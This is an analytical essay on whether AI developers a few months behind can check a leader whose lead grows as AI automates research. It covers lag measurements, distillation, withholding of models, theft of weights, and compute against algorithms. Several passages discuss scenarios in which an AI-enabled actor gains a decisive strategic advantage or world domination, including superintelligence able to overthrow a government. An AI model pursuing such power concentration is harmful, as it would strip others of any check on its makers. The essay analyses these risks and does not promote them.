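# Whether trailing AI developers can check a leader whose lead compounds

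## The question and the terms it needs

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable AI systems. When one releases a better model, others usually have something comparable within months. Many people count on this small gap to keep any single company or state from dominating the rest. But the gap became this small while humans did nearly all of the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that these companies aim to automate their research too. If they succeed, a leader's better models would speed up work on its next ones. People who study AI disagree about whether rivals a few months behind could still hold such a leader back.

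People who think trailing developers could check a leader start from how technology usually spreads. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrased their view before arguing against it. On this view, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, no one project is likely to out-innovate the rest of the world combined, and trade and theft spread what each project learns. There will therefore always be other AI systems only slightly less powerful than the best one, and coalitions will form against whoever is in front. People who hold this view often cite Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). He set it out in a guest passage in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Christiano argued that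 a small group with a better technology still does further research more slowly than everyone else put together, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. He also argued that the group will usually sell or lease its technology, because wider use makes it more valuable, and that even in war, allies share technology until at most a handful of factions remain.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the opposite expectation the dominance doctrine. Its proponents hold that once AI systems do most AI research, any gap between developers can only widen, so even a small lead at that point becomes impossible to close. One proponent, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote that a lead of months could be decisive. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, predicted in an early pitch to investors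 that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. It made a related case in November 2026, when it was about to sell shares to the public. In that presentation, transcribed by Willison (2026), a co-founder described improvements that let the company train the same model with a fraction of the computing power, build on each other, are hard for rivals to replicate, and may come faster once Claude can discover them by itself. A company selling shares has every reason to describe its lead as durable, so the presentation is better evidence of what Anthropic hopes for than of what will happen.

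Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI capabilities will change. In a comment under Grace's post, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes would give someone an overwhelming advantage, especially if most of the world did not see them coming. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception. He now thinks they could happen. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, reports his estimate of a one-in-three chance, on the current trajectory, that within a year there is a superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human ability) powerful enough to overthrow the government. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that before 2029 an explosion of progress yields AI more competent than any human expert.

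### Calendar lag, capability gap and catch-up time

The leader is the developer or state with the most capable AI systems, and a follower is any developer or state behind it. People usually describe the distance between them by the calendar lag, which is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current capability. The capability gap is the difference between what the two sides' systems can do on the same date, and it can grow while the calendar lag stays the same.

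A follower can stay six months behind the leader while the gap in capability between their systems grows. If AI improves slowly, the leader's model of six months ago is nearly as good as its model of today, and many users would not notice the difference. But suppose AI-run research packs what used to be five years of improvement into six months. The follower will still have everything the leader has today in another six months, but for now its systems are worse by five years of progress at the old pace.

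At the present pace the gap is modest. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, about 4.4 months behind closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. At that lag, closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If progress were four times as fast, the same lag would mean a ratio of about nine. As long as the lag stays the same, the ratio grows only if progress accelerates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, reports an average lag of four months in early 2026 and a gap of eight points on its capability index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

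The lag can change. Followers can also use AI for research, and *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers in the race for self-improving systems. If faster research also means faster imitation, a lag of six months might shrink to two, and the capability gap might hardly grow. If only the leader's research speeds up, the lag lengthens, and the gap grows because of both the leader's faster progress and the longer lag.

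Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. It would equal the calendar lag if the follower retraced the leader's steps at the leader's old pace. The follower could be faster because of diffusion, the spread of much of what the leader knows through publication, imitation, hiring, theft or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). It could also be much slower if it lacks compute, the computing power used to train and run models and do experiments.

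A very large capability gap can therefore coincide with a short catch-up time, which makes the lead fragile. In the interview with Patel, Christiano worries that China could steal the superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion, after which it would be too risky for the American companies to slow down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay on automating AI development, similarly warns that if some developers pause, those who continue could take over the lead. The dominance doctrine's claim that gaps can only widen holds if little leaks from the leader and the leader never pauses.

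### Research feedback, takeoff and decisive advantage

Research feedback is the process in which better AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones. In Chan and colleagues' account, AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge a developer's effective workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it again. They look first to software for a rapid loop because developers can use new software in their research almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. The loop may still die out because ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a long training run can take three months or more.

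Many writers call this recursive self-improvement, though they do not all mean the same thing. Anthropic uses the phrase only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which no system could do when the company wrote its essay. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases in which progress only speeds up by some multiple. Research feedback has this wider sense, so it can matter long before AI does all of the research. Ord worries that the process widens the capability gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

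Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Grace observed in 2014 that people who doubted that one project could dictate the future often doubted that it could overtake the whole world in less than a month. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a slower, "soft" takeoff might be enough for one project to dictate the future. By soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. A few months later he decided that a key part of his argument had an important flaw, and he later offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

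DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a term from chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom's reasoning, as Grace summarises it, resembles the six-month example. Leading projects in the past have been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If takeoff accelerates, a project just behind the leader may have begun its own takeoff and still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Bostrom also named other influences on the gap, including how readily ideas spread and whether governments regulate the winner or take its winnings.

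World domination would require a very large gain in productivity. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise to outcompete everyone else. That estimate assumes a small team, but the leading developers are no longer small. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. By the same reasoning, a developer with a hundred times the budget would need a hundredfold rise, which is much smaller but still large.

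A very capable system also does not give anyone a decisive advantage by itself. Grace pointed out that copies of one AI might together outperform humanity but not act as one power, because different parties control them. The advantage also depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Rivals would still very much mind some lesser outcomes. One is what RAND, the American policy research organisation, calls "decisive economic advantage", a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

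### How a follower can check a leader

A check is anything a rival does, or could credibly do, that limits how the leader uses its advantage. The obvious way is to match the leader's systems, or come close enough that the leader gains little by using them aggressively. For example, a rival with nearly equal AI can find the same software flaws and patch them. Whether a rival can keep up this closely depends above all on how far behind it is and how much capability each month of lag represents. Chan and colleagues argue that the existing checks within and between states and companies work only while "no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". They suggest that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, though they allow that diffusion could help to preserve the checks.

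A follower can instead give customers and governments somewhere else to go. Its systems do not have to equal the leader's, only be good enough for the job, and it helps if they are cheaper. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues for open-weight models on these grounds. In September 2026 it found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price, and judged that either kind would do for tasks of under eight hours. Mozilla is an advocate, but its reasoning is sound within limits. An alternative can survive some lag, and it limits the price and terms that a leader can set for work that both sides' systems can do. An alternative does much less against a leader that keeps its best system for itself. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, objected in June 2026 that Anthropic was using its top model for its own frontier research,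 and that this increased the imbalance of power.

Other strengths depend little on having good AI, such as nuclear weapons, control over the supply of chips, or the law. A government does not need its own model to regulate a company or seize its computers. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets "confiscated by force" than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. Chan and colleagues write that the prospect of a decisive lead could push rival states to take or threaten preemptive action.

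Threats and bargains of this kind depend least on the lag, since a nuclear-armed state can make them whether it is two months or two years behind in AI. But the rival has to act before the leader's systems can defeat whatever it is threatening to use, and Aschenbrenner expects the military advantage from superintelligence to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. The rival also has to know roughly what the leader has.

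### Leaders and followers in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are at the front. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared publicly available models on 3 December, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest. OpenAI is very close; Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Fable on Epoch AI's index and three points behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Google also had new models out.

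Chinese companies lead among developers of open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as the Chinese names to know. On Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the American frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an American developer of open-weight models can be a follower to a Chinese one.

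All of these are public models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. Chan and colleagues note that companies first use the systems relevant to automating research internally, and that a company could automate a good deal without outsiders seeing it. Willison noticed a possible sign of this in figures that OpenAI published. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from around 150 dollars in early July 2026 to around 600 by late August, and Willison's best guess was that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Private models matter most for research feedback, because the leader uses them for its research. A follower 93 days behind the public version of Claude may be further behind the version that Anthropic's own researchers use, unless the follower also has a stronger unreleased model.

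## How far behind followers have been

To measure a calendar lag, researchers take a follower's score on a test, find the first leader model that scored as high, and count the days since its release. Raschka used an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier, on 1 September. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

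This kind of lag grows by a day each day until a follower releases something better, and then it drops. The count starts when a leader first reaches a level, so the lag would have reached 93 days even if the leaders had released nothing after September. A follower can therefore show a two-month lag when the capability gap is zero. There was also a real gap on 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368 was 31 points above Kimi's.

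Followers look closest to the leader when they release a new model. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 175 days in December 2026.

Nearly all the studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing followers with leaders. Chinese followers publish many of their best models, so the comparison captures them fairly well. But a company like Google, which trails slightly and keeps its best models closed, counts as a leader.

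### General ability

Epoch AI avoids the launch-day problem by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times on random resamples of the test results. An open model counted as level if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. This gave the average lag of four months. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average rose to six months. So estimates can differ by two months because of how strictly they define catching up.

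The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has found lags of six to eight months. It downloads open-weight models, runs them on its own servers, and combines the results using a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In June the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it probably the best open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

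The size of the gap also depends on the task, and assessments of the Chinese model Kimi K3 differed widely within days of its launch in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind overall and more likely six. British and American government testers then published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which put it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi and an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

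### Hacking

Hacking is one of the skills a follower most needs to match to check a leader. The fullest public comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw or breaking a piece of cryptography. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, at all four levels of difficulty.

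AISI also tested how far models could get in attacks on simulated company networks. One attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going. The second weakness would be more serious for a follower that hopes to automate its research, because research also requires long plans.

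In October 2026 Epoch AI combined many tests and estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking. The best open-weight model by then was Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so the difference between Epoch's estimate and AISI's four to seven months may mean little.

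### Public and private tests

Followers can build training tasks that closely resemble a public test, and its questions can slip into their training data. If this happens more with followers than with leaders, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks supports this. For each benchmark, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model passing a given score, usually at every five percentage points. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to have.

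The true difference may be smaller than measured. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. Some of the tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of one, which would have helped the closed models.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91.4% against 92.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On PortBench, a non-public test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. PortBench's secrecy explains only part of the wider gap, because all the models in CAISI's table scored above 90% on GPQA, which left little room for their scores to differ. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repairs that left more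 room, GLM-5.2 trailed by 14 points.

Z.ai claimed that its own model, GLM-5.2, ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. But CAISI found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have practised for.

People who use the models for real work also tend to notice a larger gap. Researchers at Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, with about as much context as a new employee would get. No model was reliably good enough, but the closed models did best on well-defined work like coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even there. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the better product around Fable and largely to the limits of benchmarks. Four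 months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar ones it is probably six months or more.

### Gaps among American companies

The American companies are closer together, and the order changes often. On Epoch's general index in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169. Google's new Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which was then six weeks old. Mantell and Stewart note that Google had not been so near the front since February, when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model scored just under 157, slightly above every other model at the time. In early September, Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, still scored only 157, but six weeks later Google was nearly level with the leaders again.

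Meta fell further behind before it recovered. In the summer of 2024 its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model, according to Epoch AI. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 133.5 on the index as Epoch then calculated it. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored higher in September 2024, so Meta was about seven months behind. Eleven days after Maverick came out, OpenAI released o3, which scored 144.

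A year later Meta was back near the front. In April 2026 its Muse Spark scored 155.1, against 157.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic and OpenAI had first passed Muse Spark's level two months earlier. The studies of open-weight models covered Meta's decline but not its recovery, because Meta offered Muse Spark only through its own service.

Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Meta's newer Muse Wonder on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in October 2026. It also overtook GPT-6 Astra, which was joint first on Epoch's index that month. Since two respected indices rank GPT-6 Astra so differently, a gap of a few points between companies is weak evidence of which is ahead.

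Google and Meta each fell half a year behind and recovered within a year. Humans still ran most of the research at the time, however, and both companies had far more money than most followers.

### Whether developers are converging

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, asked whether developers improve most where they trail. They used ratings from Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The ratings work as in chess, so a model 100 points ahead of another wins about 64% of the votes between them. The analysis covers March 2024 to September 2026 and eight categories, including coding, maths and creative writing. For 12 developers with enough releases, Raman and colleagues compared how far each trailed its best rival in a category before a release with how much its new model gained in that category.

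The estimated coefficient was 0.48. Suppose a developer trails its best rival by 30 points in maths and 20 in creative writing. Its next model will tend to gain 4.8 points more in maths than in creative writing, after allowing for the developer's usual gains in each category and for developers' general gains in each that quarter. A coefficient of zero would mean that trailing made no difference, and one would mean that the next model made up all of the extra ten points. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers, and chance swings in the ratings do not seem to explain it.

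The coefficient of 0.48 mainly describes where developers direct their effort, or where they find gains easiest. It does not mean that followers halve their distance to the leader with each release. The leader improves in the meantime, and the calculation removes each developer's usual rate of progress, which also removes any steady advantage that a leader has.

The better evidence of convergence in the same paper is that the models behind the leader have moved closer to it. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53%, to the twentieth by 61% and to the fiftieth by 66%. Part of this could come from leaders releasing several models each, but the number of different developers within 100 points of the top also rose 2.4-fold. Customers on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, also spread their use over more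 developers.

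## How followers have kept up, and which routes a leader can close

Followers with far less money have stayed within months of the leader. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with so little compute can keep up by finding better algorithms and data of its own, copying richer companies' innovations, or using those companies' models, mostly by training on the models' outputs.

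Epoch AI adds that a method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new training technique halves the compute that everyone needs, a company with ten times its rival's compute still has ten times as much.

A follower can overtake the leader only through its own discoveries. Copying the leader's techniques or training on its model's answers brings the follower towards a level the leader has already reached, and the leader moves on in the meantime. Catching up this way can still make overtaking easier later, because a follower that is nearly level needs only a modest discovery of its own to go ahead. Often, though, a follower can check the leader just by staying close.

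Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute will out-invent those with more, because testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute. Most of the biggest innovations came from Google and OpenAI, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Scarcity does push developers to use their resources more efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, found ways to reduce the memory a model needs while running and the compute needed to train it by trial and error.

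Some innovations are also worth more to developers with more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. Switching to the transformer was worth a sixfold increase in compute at about 10^15 training operations and a 28-fold increase at 10^17. So a developer with a hundredth of the compute would gain about a fifth as much from the same idea.

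Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives followers more hope. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, so followers may find progress harder in future.

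### Publication and hiring

Knowledge leaves a company in papers, in conversation and with departing staff. Releasing a product also shows others that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has succeeded, others put people and money into an approach they might not have risked before. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, had several imitators within months, some of which used several times less training compute.

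Copying does not replace research, however. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they cannot simply look up what works. Even a follower that understood a new model perfectly on the day it was released might need three months to train its own.

Knowledge also flows towards the leader. Its researchers read the academic literature and can study open-weight models in detail. It can also hire followers' staff, usually at higher pay. Epoch AI puts early-career research salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at about twice DeepSeek's, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI doubts that copying and hiring together could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

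If the leader keeps its best models to itself, rivals can no longer learn what is possible from its products, but they may still learn it from what the leader publishes. In December 2026 Anthropic released charts that include three internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A rival can learn from such a chart that progress continues, but not how to achieve it. Departing staff could explain how, whether or not the model is public. But if AI systems do most of the research, fewer people may know the details, and this route would narrow as well.

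### Distillation

A follower distils a model by sending it very many questions and training on its answers and any visible written reasoning. Distillation meets Epoch's condition better than copying does, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

How much distillation helps depends on the skill. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models made by Alibaba. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, R1 scored 97.3% and the smallest of these models scored 83.9%. On GPQA, which needs broad scientific knowledge, R1 scored 71.5% and the same small model scored 33.8%. A follower can therefore match the leader on a few well-known tests more easily than in general ability. This may be one reason followers appear closer to the leader on public tests than on private ones.

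Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold, across a broad range of skills. It also takes surprisingly little data. About four billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But models that reason well in many settings also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and a stronger model's answers cannot fully replace this.

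American officials believe that distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). They said the companies avoided regional restrictions by using cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations".

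One of the agencies' accusations suggests that this route can work within weeks. They say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Kimi K3 came out in mid-July, so Moonshot would have had to collect the data and train on it within about six weeks.

The claim that distillation is the core of the strategy is less convincing. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which suggest that the companies wanted the data badly but are weak evidence of how good the models would have been without it. The agencies also seem to have some dates wrong. They write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used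 them for later versions of V3.

ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported the next day that China had dismissed the accusations. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. In Congress, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sided with the agencies and found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms also help supply Chinese developers' training data. Blocking distillation would not remove that help.

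Better evidence comes from American companies' efforts to make distillation harder. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). This is one anonymous source, but it suggests that distillation mattered to Z.ai and that a leader can at least partly block it. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. The company may therefore be using its own research to make up for some of what it lost from distillation.

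A leader can block distillation in several ways without withdrawing its models. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its reasoning models so that competitors cannot train on it. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Any customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers too.

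A leader can completely block distillation of a model by keeping it for internal use. Followers can then distil only the models it sells, which may be months behind those its own researchers use.

### Using the leader's model to build the next one

The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that research feedback might not protect a leader's position, because it speeds up anyone who can use the best model, including the leader's rivals. Suppose a company trains a model that helps it train a second, which helps it train a third. A follower could then use the third model to build a fourth, without having paid to develop the first two. The follower would have spent far less on research than the leader and could even end up ahead.

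Some followers already use a leader's models in their own development work. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to develop its own software. In *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, Anthropic complains that Chinese developers use American models as tools to speed up their own AI research.

But the leader has the third model first, so it can start building the fourth with it before any customer can, and it can usually afford to run more copies. The follower would get ahead only if the leader stopped or used its own model badly. Otherwise, the route Whitfill describes is a cheap way for a follower to stay close, like copying and distillation.

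The leader also does not have to sell its best model. It could use that model internally and sell a weaker one, a very capable but narrow one, or products that its AI has made. Or it could limit how much each customer can use the model. If automated research requires thousands of AI agents running for weeks, a cap could stop a rival from using the model for that and still leave most customers with all they need.

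Withholding a model is expensive, though. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company spending that much needs either revenue from customers or investors willing to wait a long time for returns. Withholding also works poorly while several companies are level. If Anthropic kept a model to itself and OpenAI sold one as good, a follower could use OpenAI's. Competition among the leading companies therefore helps to protect the followers. That protection would end if one company pulled well ahead of the others, or if they all withheld their best models.

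It is hard to tell how far this has gone. Companies always need time to test a model before release, and Anthropic's November model may reach customers soon.

### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A thief with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model, train it further, and distil it without usage limits. Theft is the only route that gives a follower a complete internal model. Keeping the model internal makes its weights more valuable to steal, because rivals cannot buy access to it.

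Weight theft does not seem to explain how followers have kept up so far. Epoch AI does not include it among the three main ways they keep up, and the American agencies' accusations are about model outputs. Followers have had less reason to risk stealing weights because the leaders' best models are on sale and close imitations are available within months.

Today a stolen model would soon be out of date, because the weights do not contain the methods or data the thief would need to make a better one. This could change if AI systems do most AI research. A stolen model that can do AI research could help the thief develop those methods and data, as in Whitfill's argument, and the leader could not cut off access to it. Christiano worries about this kind of theft.

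To close this route, a leader can give fewer people access to the weights and store them on computers that aren't connected to the internet, though both measures can slow its own researchers. A follower that stole the weights would still need enough compute to run many copies. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers, so the leader would probably pull ahead again.

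### Compute or algorithms

How much a chip shortage hurts a follower depends on what gives the leader its lead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes the lead mainly to compute. The paper compares the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It uses a regression to divide the differences among four causes: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, each developer's efficiency, and factors particular to each model.

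For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The top score rose from 30% with Meta's Llama 2 to 85% with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. Over the same period, shared progress in algorithms had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. By the same regression, if the leader scores 80%, a follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would score about 64%.

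Mertens and colleagues also found that some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, with the differences mostly in smaller models. This "secret sauce" could in principle make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. But DeepSeek, the follower best known for its efficiency, was only about 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, while Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. The measure also includes any gains from distilling a stronger model, so part of a developer's apparent skill may come from that model.

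In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Mertens and colleagues assumed about 40 times that many for GPT-4.5, a much weaker model from early 2025. If these figures are even roughly right, more training compute cannot explain the improvement.

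The two findings mostly describe different periods. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, and their data end just as such models were spreading. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) uses Kaplan's figures to illustrate how much has changed since. After pretraining, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The gains came from the reinforcement learning that followed pretraining.

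Mertens and colleagues also had to rely on outsiders' estimates of training compute for large closed models, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. When they left out the models whose compute was estimated, compute was still the largest cause of progress at the frontier.

If compute decides who leads, a follower without it will fall behind at the frontier however much it copies. It can still reach any fixed level of ability with less and less compute. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a low score, fell 50-fold over the period. The follower can therefore provide a check that needs only a fixed level of skill, such as finding a known kind of software flaw, but not one that requires matching the leader's latest system.

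If algorithms determine who leads, a follower can do well with few chips as long as it learns the leader's methods. The lead then depends on secrecy, and one well-informed employee who changes jobs could give away many of the secrets. Some may be harder for an employee to pass on. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on publicly available recipes and data from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds for large models, much of the leader's advantage may be in data that it does not publish. A former employee could describe how the company made the data, and distillation would pass on some of what a model learned from it, but a follower would still have to recreate most of the data.

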